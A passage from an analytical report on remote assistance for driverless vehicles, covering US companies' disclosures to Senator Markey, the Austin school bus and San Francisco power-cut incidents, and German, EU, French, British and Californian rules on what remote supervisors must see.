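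The case against large fleets is therefore strongest when one person has to notice trouble in all the vehicles. When staff only answer requests, the number of vehicles per person matters less than how long requests go unanswered and how often vehicles in trouble fail to send one. US aviation rules for commercial drones address a similar question, according to Rudin and colleagues. The regulator sets no maximum number of aircraft per pilot, but the company must show that its proposed number works across the conditions in which it will fly. A comparable test for driverless vehicles would have to include simultaneous requests and vehicles in trouble that send none. If the test left out the vehicles that send none, a company could pass just by keeping its queue of requests short.

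## What do companies show their remote staff, and what has gone wrong?

The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on what that person sees and has to do. US companies had told the public little about either until 2026. That February, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, adds figures that some of them supplied later.

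### What staff see and may do

The table summarises the companies' answers. The delays are for data travelling one way between the vehicle and the control room.

| Company | What staff see or hear | What starts their work | The most they may do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Not described | A request from the truck | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Driving choices the vehicle proposes | A proposal outside the vehicle's approved behaviour | Approve or suggest a choice | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
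| Motional | Outside cameras and sensors, the vehicle's proposed plan | A request from the vehicle | Suggest a path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Not described | An uncertain or unusual situation | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Video, audio and vehicle data | A request from the vehicle or a rider | Drive the vehicle at up to 10 mph | Not given |
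| Waymo | Depends on the type of request | A request from the vehicle | Suggest a path, or in rare cases prompt a move onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | What the driving system sees, hears and intends to do | A request from the vehicle | Suggest a path | At worst 333 ms |

Zoox describes its display most fully. It shows the vehicle's planned action, which can help a supervisor decide whether to leave a stopped vehicle alone. Motional's staff also see the vehicle's proposed plan, but they have no picture or sound from the cabin, so they would find it hard to tell whether a vehicle is standing at the kerb because someone is still getting in. At Waymo, some agents check whether a vehicle is occupied or clean, while others suggest paths round obstacles, and each type of request has its own tools.

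None of the letters mentions a timer showing how long the vehicle has stood still, or a recording of the moments before the request. The companies may have both, since Markey asked about delay, driving licences and cybersecurity, but not about what remote staff see on their screens.

At all seven companies, remote staff's work mainly starts with a request or proposal from the vehicle. Zoox also writes in its letter that its team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but that staff are not involved in a vehicle's decisions until it sends a request. Zoox does not explain what the team looks for, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice a stuck vehicle that had not sent a request.

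Tesla gives its staff the most direct control. They can nudge a vehicle forwards or backwards, lock its doors, restart its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. Waymo has a tool for moving a vehicle remotely at 2 mph, but its staff have never used it outside training.

The senator's report criticises the companies for setting their own limits on delay, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. When staff advise a stopped vehicle, the extra 100 milliseconds of delay from Waymo's centres in the Philippines matter less than how long the vehicle waits for an answer. Waymo says that wait averages "a matter of seconds", but no company gave a worst case.

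Waymo was the only company to give staff numbers, with about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, far more than the five that participants in Coventry monitored best, but Waymo's agents don't watch vehicles between requests. Averaged over the week, there are about 34 trips and 340 miles of driving per hour for each agent on duty. These figures are little help in judging workload without the number of requests, which Waymo did not disclose.

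The companies also described how they check their staff's work. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, Motional measures successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve a request, and Tesla audits a random selection of requests. None mentions counting unneeded interventions separately. A company that rewards fast handling without counting these may encourage staff to approve a manoeuvre when they should wait.

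May Mobility's remote staff work shifts of less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. The simulator studies of supervision lasted an hour or two at most, so they can't show how well someone judges a request near the end of a 12-hour shift.

### What the companies withheld

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help vehicles. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is not material, because its vehicles resolve most of them before an agent answers. May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies have no standard way of counting.

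May Mobility has a point, since one company's "session" might be a two-second confirmation and another's a ten-minute rescue. But that is a reason to adopt a common definition rather than keep the data secret. To judge whether remote supervision works, outsiders would need to know how many requests vehicles send per mile, how many resolve themselves, how often an answer changes the vehicle's plan, and how often someone else reports a vehicle that has not requested help.

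Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6% by 2026. The company gave no totals, so the share could have fallen because there were fewer interactions about obstacles, more about other things, or both. Either way, a display designed around the 2022 interactions would now suit only a small part of the work.

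Markey also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo treated the information as confidential in its letter of 17 February. Two weeks later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that one of Waymo's agents had given a wrong answer.

### A school bus in Austin

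At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side that order other traffic to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry, with no divider between the two directions. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this order of events:

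1. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo vehicle, once stopped, sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo vehicle.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a car behind it did the same.

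Nobody crashed. The account doesn't give the time between these steps, and some of the first three cars may have passed after the vehicle sent its prompt.

The vehicle was right to stop, but the agent gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not established what the vehicle would have done without an answer, though staying where it was until the bus moved on would have been legal.

The case also shows a limit to the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. A vehicle can check a suggested path for obstacles, but this agent gave information about the bus, not a path. If the lane ahead was clear, an obstacle check would have found no reason to stay stopped. To reject the answer, the system would have had to prioritize its own reading of the lights and stop arms over the agent's. The doubts about the assurance in the senator's report are therefore justified, although one case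 cannot show how often it fails.

### Why might the agent have answered "No"?

The NTSB has not published the images the agent had, or said how sharp they were or how long the agent looked at them. Cameras on the bus recorded the vehicles that passed it, but not what appeared on the agent's screen in Michigan. The agency's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and named no cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warns against guessing its conclusions.

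The explanations below are therefore only hypotheses. Each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | How it could have led to "No" | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| View | Passing cars hid the stop arms, or the picture was too small or blurred to show them | The video exactly as it appeared on the agent's screen |
| Timing | The agent saw an old or frozen picture, or one taken between flashes | The time the camera took each picture, the time it appeared and the time of the answer, compared with when the bus switched on its signals |
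| Wording | The agent misunderstood "active signals", or thought the question concerned another vehicle | The full screen, including the possible answers and any mark on the bus, and the agent's training materials |
| Other drivers | Cars going past made the bus seem to be parked or finished loading | Whether those cars appeared on the screen before the answer, and the agent's own account |
| Haste or a slip | The agent answered before looking properly, or pressed the wrong button | Time spent on the request, the number of requests waiting, and a log of clicks |

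The layout of the street makes the first explanation plausible. The three westbound cars drove through a lane between the bus and the Waymo vehicle, so each could have briefly blocked the camera's view of the stop arms. If the agent looked only while a car was in the way, they might have corrected the mistake after a few more seconds of video.

An ordinary network delay is a less likely cause. The senator's report raises the possibility that the agent had outdated information, but Waymo's median delay within the US is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the vehicle drove off. The picture would have had to be much older than usual to show the bus before it activated its signals. Waymo's use of staff abroad can't explain the error either, because the agent was in Michigan.

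The wording is a problem even if it did not cause this error. The prompt combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean that it is another kind of bus or that its lights are off. "Signals" could also mean turn signals. A clearer prompt would mark the bus on the picture and ask whether its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer.

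The prompt, as the NTSB quotes it, also included no assessment by the vehicle. Participants in simulator studies mostly followed the vehicle's messages, but this prompt contained no recommendation. If the screen had shown that the system stopped because it had probably detected a stop arm, the agent would have had a reason to look again. But such a message could also lead staff to confirm the system's mistakes.

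Waymo could test several of these explanations together, because it already trains agents by replaying recorded events. It could show the Austin recording to agents who don't know the case, varying the wording of the prompt and hiding the passing cars for some of them. If nearly everyone answered "Yes" to the original version, the cause would more likely be specific to that agent or moment. If many answered "No", the display or the question would need to change.

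A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the vehicle past children who are crossing the road instead of keeping it waiting. Waymo could therefore require stronger evidence for a "No", such as a second agent's agreement or a few seconds of video in which the lights stay off. Koopman mentions apps that track school buses as another source of information. An agent who knew that the bus had just reached a scheduled stop would be less likely to think it was parked.

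### The other school bus incidents

Remote agents may not have caused every such incident. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating in October 2025 after a case in which, by its account, a Waymo vehicle came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA's description of the manoeuvre does not mention a remote agent.

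That December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a vehicle that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software update had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update in November 2025. NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo said it had received no school bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a vehicle can illegally pass a school bus without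 being cited.

The later incidents could have at least three different causes, and each would need a different remedy:

- **The vehicle didn't recognise the signals and sent no request.** A better display would make no difference, because no agent was looking at it.
- **The vehicle asked, and the agent gave a wrong answer.** The agent may have needed a clearer view, a better question or more time.
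- **The vehicle asked but drove on before the answer arrived, or despite a correct one.** Waymo would need to change how the vehicle behaves while it waits, or how it treats the answer.

Investigators need the log of requests and answers, as well as video of the bus, to tell software failures from human errors. The Austin case of 12 January involved a human error and happened after the software update, so counting it only as a failed software fix would be misleading. Counting the other incidents as human errors without such a log would also be misleading.

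The number of known incidents also depends on how they are detected. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Koopman points out that Austin's buses have cameras to catch drivers who pass them, while the Atlanta reports depended on people seeing the vehicles. The difference between the cities may therefore be due more to the cameras than to the vehicles' behaviour.

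### A power cut and a queue of requests

The agent in Austin had one bus to judge. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, many vehicles needed answers at the same time. Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, explained that vehicles that request confirmation at a dark traffic signal wait until an agent answers. The SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the same day. Together, they show how the problem developed:

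| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark. Waymo's vehicles have no notable trouble crossing these junctions in the first hours. |
| About 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic. |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual number, and answers take longer. |
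| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo vehicle on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, and the city sends companies a message to avoid the area. A Waymo vehicle blocks one of the fire crews. |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher who called Waymo about that vehicle is still on hold. |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated vehicles. |

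Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time driving in the affected area. The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and one vehicle could stop several times.

In more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to collect the rest. Some of the stops in the 96% may still have caused harm, since a vehicle that blocked a junction for half an hour would count the same as one that drove off after two minutes. The city has asked for the length and location of each stop, but Waymo treats this information as confidential.

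The total also includes vehicles stopped by heavy traffic rather than dark signals. Waymo adds that nobody can be certain which vehicles needed remote help without an expert review of each stop.

The published totals do not fully explain the backlog. Even if each of the fleet's 7,000 or so crossings at dark signals had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have handled them in about 50 minutes each. The number of agents on duty that evening is not public, but the requests must have arrived in a rush, taken longer than usual or needed agents with a particular certification. An average number of vehicles per agent would not show any of these problems. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

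City dispatchers, who knew which vehicles mattered most, also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, including 53 minutes on one call. They could have told an agent that a vehicle was blocking an ambulance, which the vehicle's own request might not have shown. During a surge, a supervisor needs such reports attached to the vehicle on the screen and moved to the front of the queue.

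Suspending the ride service did not clear the streets at once, because vehicles already waiting at junctions still needed answers from remote staff. Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) also quotes a Waymo director who explained that vehicles don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals once they have been notified of a regional power cut.

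Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queue. But police officers directed traffic at some of the dark junctions that day, and a vehicle that doesn't ask for confirmation has to recognise an officer's instructions by itself. Recognising those instructions was still a problem when Waymo recalled its fleet in November 2026.

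## What do laws and standards require the supervisor to be told?

US companies largely decide what their remote staff see. A law can limit this choice by specifying what information the supervisor must receive, or it can require only that the company supervise its vehicles and let it decide what to display. After an incident like the one in Austin, an investigator can check whether a legally required camera view was on the agent's screen, but if the law requires only supervision, an agent watching a poor picture still counts as supervising.

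### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany regulates driverless vehicles in its Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, last amended in May 2026). The Act defines the technical supervisor as the person who can deactivate a vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. *Forschungsbedarf Teleoperation*, from the federal road research institute (BASt), classes this role as remote assistance and dates its introduction to 2021.

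Suppose the taxi is behind the delivery van on a German street with a solid centre line. Because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, the taxi must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It must then propose a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, and send the supervisor data for judging the situation. The supervisor must evaluate the proposal and approve it if the data are sufficient to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.

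Under the condition about data, a supervisor who can't see enough has no duty to release the taxi, for example when the picture doesn't show whether the oncoming lane is clear. Nothing published shows whether the agent in Austin could have answered "cannot tell".

When the vehicle cannot handle some other problem, the supervisor may choose the manoeuvre instead of waiting for the vehicle to propose one. The vehicle still does the driving, and it must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

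The Act gives the supervisor four duties. The items in the last column of the table are inferred from each duty, since the Act does not list them.

| What prompts the supervisor | What the supervisor must do | What the supervisor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle displays a manoeuvre for release | Evaluate it, and release it if the conditions are met | The planned path, the traffic around it, and why the vehicle can't continue normally |
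| The vehicle signals that it needs deactivating | Deactivate the automated driving at once | Little beyond the signal itself |
| The vehicle reports its functional status | Assess the report and take any safety measures needed | Which functions have failed and which still work |
| The vehicle enters a minimal risk condition | Contact the passengers at once and take any safety measures needed | Where the vehicle is, who is inside, and what is approaching |

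All four duties begin with a signal from the vehicle or a change in its state. The Act also requires the vehicle to operate without permanent monitoring by the supervisor. A taxi that has misclassified the van as queueing traffic would not send a proposal, report a fault or enter a minimal risk condition, so none of the four duties would apply. German law therefore regulates in some detail how the supervisor responds to a request, but has little on how the supervisor should notice a vehicle that hasn't sent a request.

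### How much data is enough?

A second set of rules, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), adds technical detail. Its part on displays mentions "sufficient" data for assessing the situation but does not specify a camera angle, picture quality or maximum delay. One company might therefore send a single forward picture and another a live view all round the vehicle, and both could argue that they comply. The company must also provide rooms and computer systems suited to the supervisor's duties, but this requirement does not specify what the screens must show either.

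The ordinance is stricter about finding out why a vehicle stopped. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. A supervisor can hardly establish this from a forward camera alone.

The cause of a stop also determines whether the supervisor can help remotely. If a traffic situation stopped the vehicle, releasing a manoeuvre may be enough. If a defect stopped it, the supervisor must control the vehicle manually until someone has repaired the defect, either from a seat in the vehicle or, at walking pace, with a remote control from no more than six metres away. A message that reads only "stopped, assistance needed" would leave the supervisor unsure whether to release a manoeuvre or travel to the vehicle.

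The ordinance makes an exception when the stopped vehicle endangers traffic. Someone must then remove it from the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from stored data. The supervisor therefore needs to know what the vehicle is blocking before making a full diagnosis.

Vehicles without conventional driving controls can leave a minimal risk condition only when the supervisor initiates the departure. This prevents a vehicle from driving off while the danger remains, but it could lengthen a queue of requests. In an event like San Francisco's power cut, every such vehicle that had entered a minimal risk condition would have to wait for its own investigation, even if the traffic signals were working again.

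Supervisors must also have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, a driving licence and training from the manufacturer. They may use assistants with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These assistants must retrain every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated disruptions. Such a test could reveal a confusing display, but its purpose under the ordinance is to assess the assistant.

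The Road Traffic Act requires the company to store data on each intervention, including the delay and bandwidth of the connection. It doesn't require the display to show the delay to the supervisor, who could have used it at the time. The company must also record when the supervisor released manoeuvres, but not when the supervisor declined proposals, so it would be hard to calculate from the required data how often supervisors rightly held back.

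The Act allows the federal vehicle authority to give universities the non-personal data from these records for accident research and similar purposes.

### Remote driving is a separate job

Since 1 December 2025, Germany has also allowed people to drive vehicles remotely on public roads. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) treats the remote person as the vehicle's driver. That person may drive only one vehicle at a time, at no more than 80 km/h, from a workstation in Germany.

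Here the rules specify the display in detail. For cars and vans, the driver must have a forward view at least 210 degrees wide and 40 degrees high. Even in darkness, the picture must be good enough to identify still and moving objects and where they are heading. The driver must hear sounds from around the vehicle in a way that helps with spatial awareness, and must not be able to switch them off. The display must also show the stopping distance, the vehicle's path and the current delay.

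The ordinance defines delay precisely. It adds the time from capturing a picture to showing it in full on the screen to the time a control command takes to reach the vehicle's steering or brakes. The total may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the company takes additional measures. Above that limit, a signal must warn the driver, and the system must calculate a lower speed:

*adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay in seconds*

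At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the adapted speed is 40 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle travels about 2.8 metres during the delay, the same distance as at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The rule therefore limits how far the vehicle moves before the driver can affect it, and allows a longer delay if the vehicle slows down.

These are the most detailed display rules among the laws compared here, but they apply after someone has decided to drive. They do not require the screen to show why a vehicle signaled for help or what its own system was about to do. A remote driver whose display meets every requirement could still take over a taxi that was about to pass the van by itself.

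The ordinance leaves the rules for autonomous vehicles unchanged, so its delay limit doesn't apply to the technical supervisor. However, VDA, the German car industry's association, thinks technical supervisors could conceivably carry out manoeuvres by remote driving. Such a supervisor would need the vehicle's proposal and fault reports first, and the wide view and delay display after deciding to drive.

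### What the EU and France require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its current consolidated version dates from March 2026. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) lists what the regulation required in January 2024, when it applied several conditions to vehicles whose safety concept included a "remote intervention operator":

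- Cameras or similar systems had to show the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings, so that the operator could assess both.
- Passengers had to be able to call the operator through an audiovisual link.
- The operator had to be able to open powered doors remotely.
- The vehicle had to report major faults and what it could still do, and warn the operator when it reached the limits of its operational design domain.

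The regulation named the inside view and the passenger link, which German law leaves to the company's judgement. An inside view would help at long passenger stops, which are easy to misjudge. But according to the ministry's summary, the regulation didn't require the vehicle to show its planned manoeuvre or how long it had been stationary.

It was also less strict than Germany about restarting, allowing a vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition once its own checks, an operator or both had confirmed that the cause was gone. If a vehicle misdiagnosed its own fault, a self-check alone might repeat the mistake, whereas a person investigating the fault might notice it.

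The regulation paid more attention to human error in its rules for how authorities test vehicles. They had to assess errors and misunderstandings by the remote operator, lost connections and situations in which no operator was available. The vehicle's recorder also had to store the requests that the vehicle and the operator sent each other. Investigators of the school bus incidents need this kind of log.

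French law defines remote intervention as activating or deactivating the system; ordering, changing or stopping a manoeuvre; approving one that the vehicle proposes; or changing the route and stops. This definition implies that the vehicle's proposal appears on a screen, but doesn't state what else the operator should see. Operators need special authorisation and a licence for the type of vehicle.

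The ministry's non-binding document discusses what this leaves unclear and concludes that watching the road or the vehicle's condition isn't remote intervention by itself, although it may lead to intervention. Someone who only watches a fleet might therefore not need the operator's authorisation. The ministry adds that anyone carrying out safety tasks still needs authorisation under the company's safety management system.

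It also covers an operator who wants to zoom in on an object. If the driving system uses the same camera, zooming changes what the system can perceive, so the ministry suggests allowing it only when the system is inactive or the operator has separate cameras. A supervisor who wanted a closer look at a road worker's gestures while the taxi waited with its driving system still active would therefore need separate cameras. Enlarging the image on the supervisor's screen would not affect the driving system, but it would add no detail.

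### Britain, California and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles that travel with no user in charge. It makes the operator responsible for detecting problems during a journey as well as responding to them, which goes further than the German supervisor's four duties. For example, the operator would be responsible for detecting that a taxi was stuck behind a van, even if the taxi had sent no request for help. But the Act leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations and does not list what the operator's staff must see.

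California's 2018 rules for driverless testing required a communication link that gave the remote operator the vehicle's location and status, and let the operator talk to passengers during a dangerous failure. Assembly Bill 1777, another California law, requires companies from July 2026 to provide an emergency telephone line and to fit vehicles with a device that lets emergency crews talk to a remote operator. The telephone line would be of little use if callers waited on hold, as San Francisco's dispatchers did during the power cut.

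A French ministry considers the remote operator responsible for an intervention even when a police officer has asked for it. The operator would therefore need to see the scene as well as hear the officer.

The United Nations has worked on common rules for automated driving systems. Future Transport News' *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver* reported that the planned regulation would include clauses on remote operation but would be technologically neutral, so it would not specify practices. Countries could then adopt the same regulation and still have control rooms with very different displays.

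### Standards and guides

Standards can add detail that laws leave out. In Britain, BSI Flex 1886 covers the technical systems for remote operation, and BSI Flex 1887 covers human factors. Both are guides, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from their recommendations.

An ISO standard sold by BSI, the British standards body, covers remote support for low-speed automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods on fixed routes. According to its published scope, it specifies performance requirements, test procedures and the data that the vehicle and control room must exchange, but not communication protocols. The scope does not list the required data or give the permitted delay, and the full text is not free to read.

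The standard covers remote monitoring, assistance and very limited remote driving, and sets conditions for activating each. A company following it would therefore have to consider when someone should be watching. The standard excludes strategic functions, which usually means planning the trip, but French law counts a change of route as remote intervention, so a road closure may be treated differently under the two.

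Even the basic roles are defined differently across documents. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* notes that SAE's standard allows a "remote driver" to sit inside the vehicle, away from the driver's seat, whereas BSI Flex 1887 and a United Nations working document place that person outside. A minimum camera view requirement written for someone outside the vehicle could make little sense for a passenger who can look out of the window.

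### The rules compared

The table covers information that must reach the person in the control room. The EU column follows the French ministry's summary from January 2024.

| Information | German technical supervisor | German remote driver | EU remote intervention operator | French definition of remote intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Not mentioned, only data for judging the situation | Required | Required, inside and outside | Not mentioned |
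| Vehicle state | Required | Required | Required for major faults | Not mentioned |
| Reason for the request | Required for faults only | Not mentioned | Required for major faults and limits of the operational design domain | Not mentioned |
| Proposed manoeuvre | Required if continuing would break a traffic rule | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Implied, since the operator may approve one |
| Connection quality | Not mentioned for display, but stored | Required, as measured delay | Not mentioned for display | Not mentioned |
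| Passenger contact | Required after a minimal risk condition | Required for information to passengers | Required, as an audiovisual link | Not mentioned |

None of these rules requires every vehicle to give the reason for every request for help. The closest are the duties to report faults and limits, but a vehicle can also request help when all its equipment is working and it is within its operational design domain, for example because it can't interpret a reflection in a puddle. A display could therefore meet the rules without showing the supervisor why the vehicle requested help.

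### Should rules prescribe the display?

Common minimum requirements would make it easier to compare companies. The delay figures that US companies gave Senator Markey may leave out the time taken by cameras and screens. Germany's remote driving rules define where the delay measurement starts and ends, so an authority can compare two companies' figures. A minimum would also prevent a company from saving money by leaving out a view that supervisors rarely use but need when an ambulance is behind the vehicle.

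Minimum requirements would also help investigators. If a law required the system to record the supervisor's screen, they could more easily establish the cause of the wrong answer in Austin. German and EU rules require companies to store commands or requests, but those records don't necessarily include the picture the supervisor saw.

A rule could require a design before anyone knows whether it works. Bogg and Birrell's amber alert, for example, reduced both needed and unneeded interventions, and a law requiring an amber border after ten seconds could have made both effects permanent.

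The work also changes. Obstacles once dominated Motional's remote interactions, and a display rule written then would fit few of its cases now. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs* expects even the definitions of remote operation to evolve as the industry matures. VDA argues that Germany's detailed and complex regulation requires companies and authorities to adapt quickly to new requirements. VDA is an industry association with an interest in flexible rules, but its point also applies to regulators, because an ordinance usually takes longer to change than a display.

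These objections apply much more strongly to rules about layout than to rules about information. A law could require that the supervisor be able to see the reason for a stop without prescribing the colour, position or wording of the message. The company could then test several displays and replace one that misled people. The law would still need to define "reason", because "vehicle stopped" might otherwise count as one.

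A regulator could also prescribe a test and let each company design its own display. Two companies with different screens could both pass if their supervisors recognised the same stops as needing help. This avoids locking in one design, but companies may then design for the test. If it included only stops at green lights, for example, they might reduce errors there and neglect passenger stops. The regulator would have to change the test cases regularly and keep some secret.

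Germany's remote driving ordinance partly addresses the problem of rules becoming outdated. It expires on 30 November 2030, and each company must commission independent research into the effects of its remote driving and whether the ordinance's requirements are suitable. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so only vehicles registered by the end of November 2027 will have one due before the ordinance expires. For later vehicles, lawmakers deciding what should replace the ordinance will have to rely on the annual interim reports.
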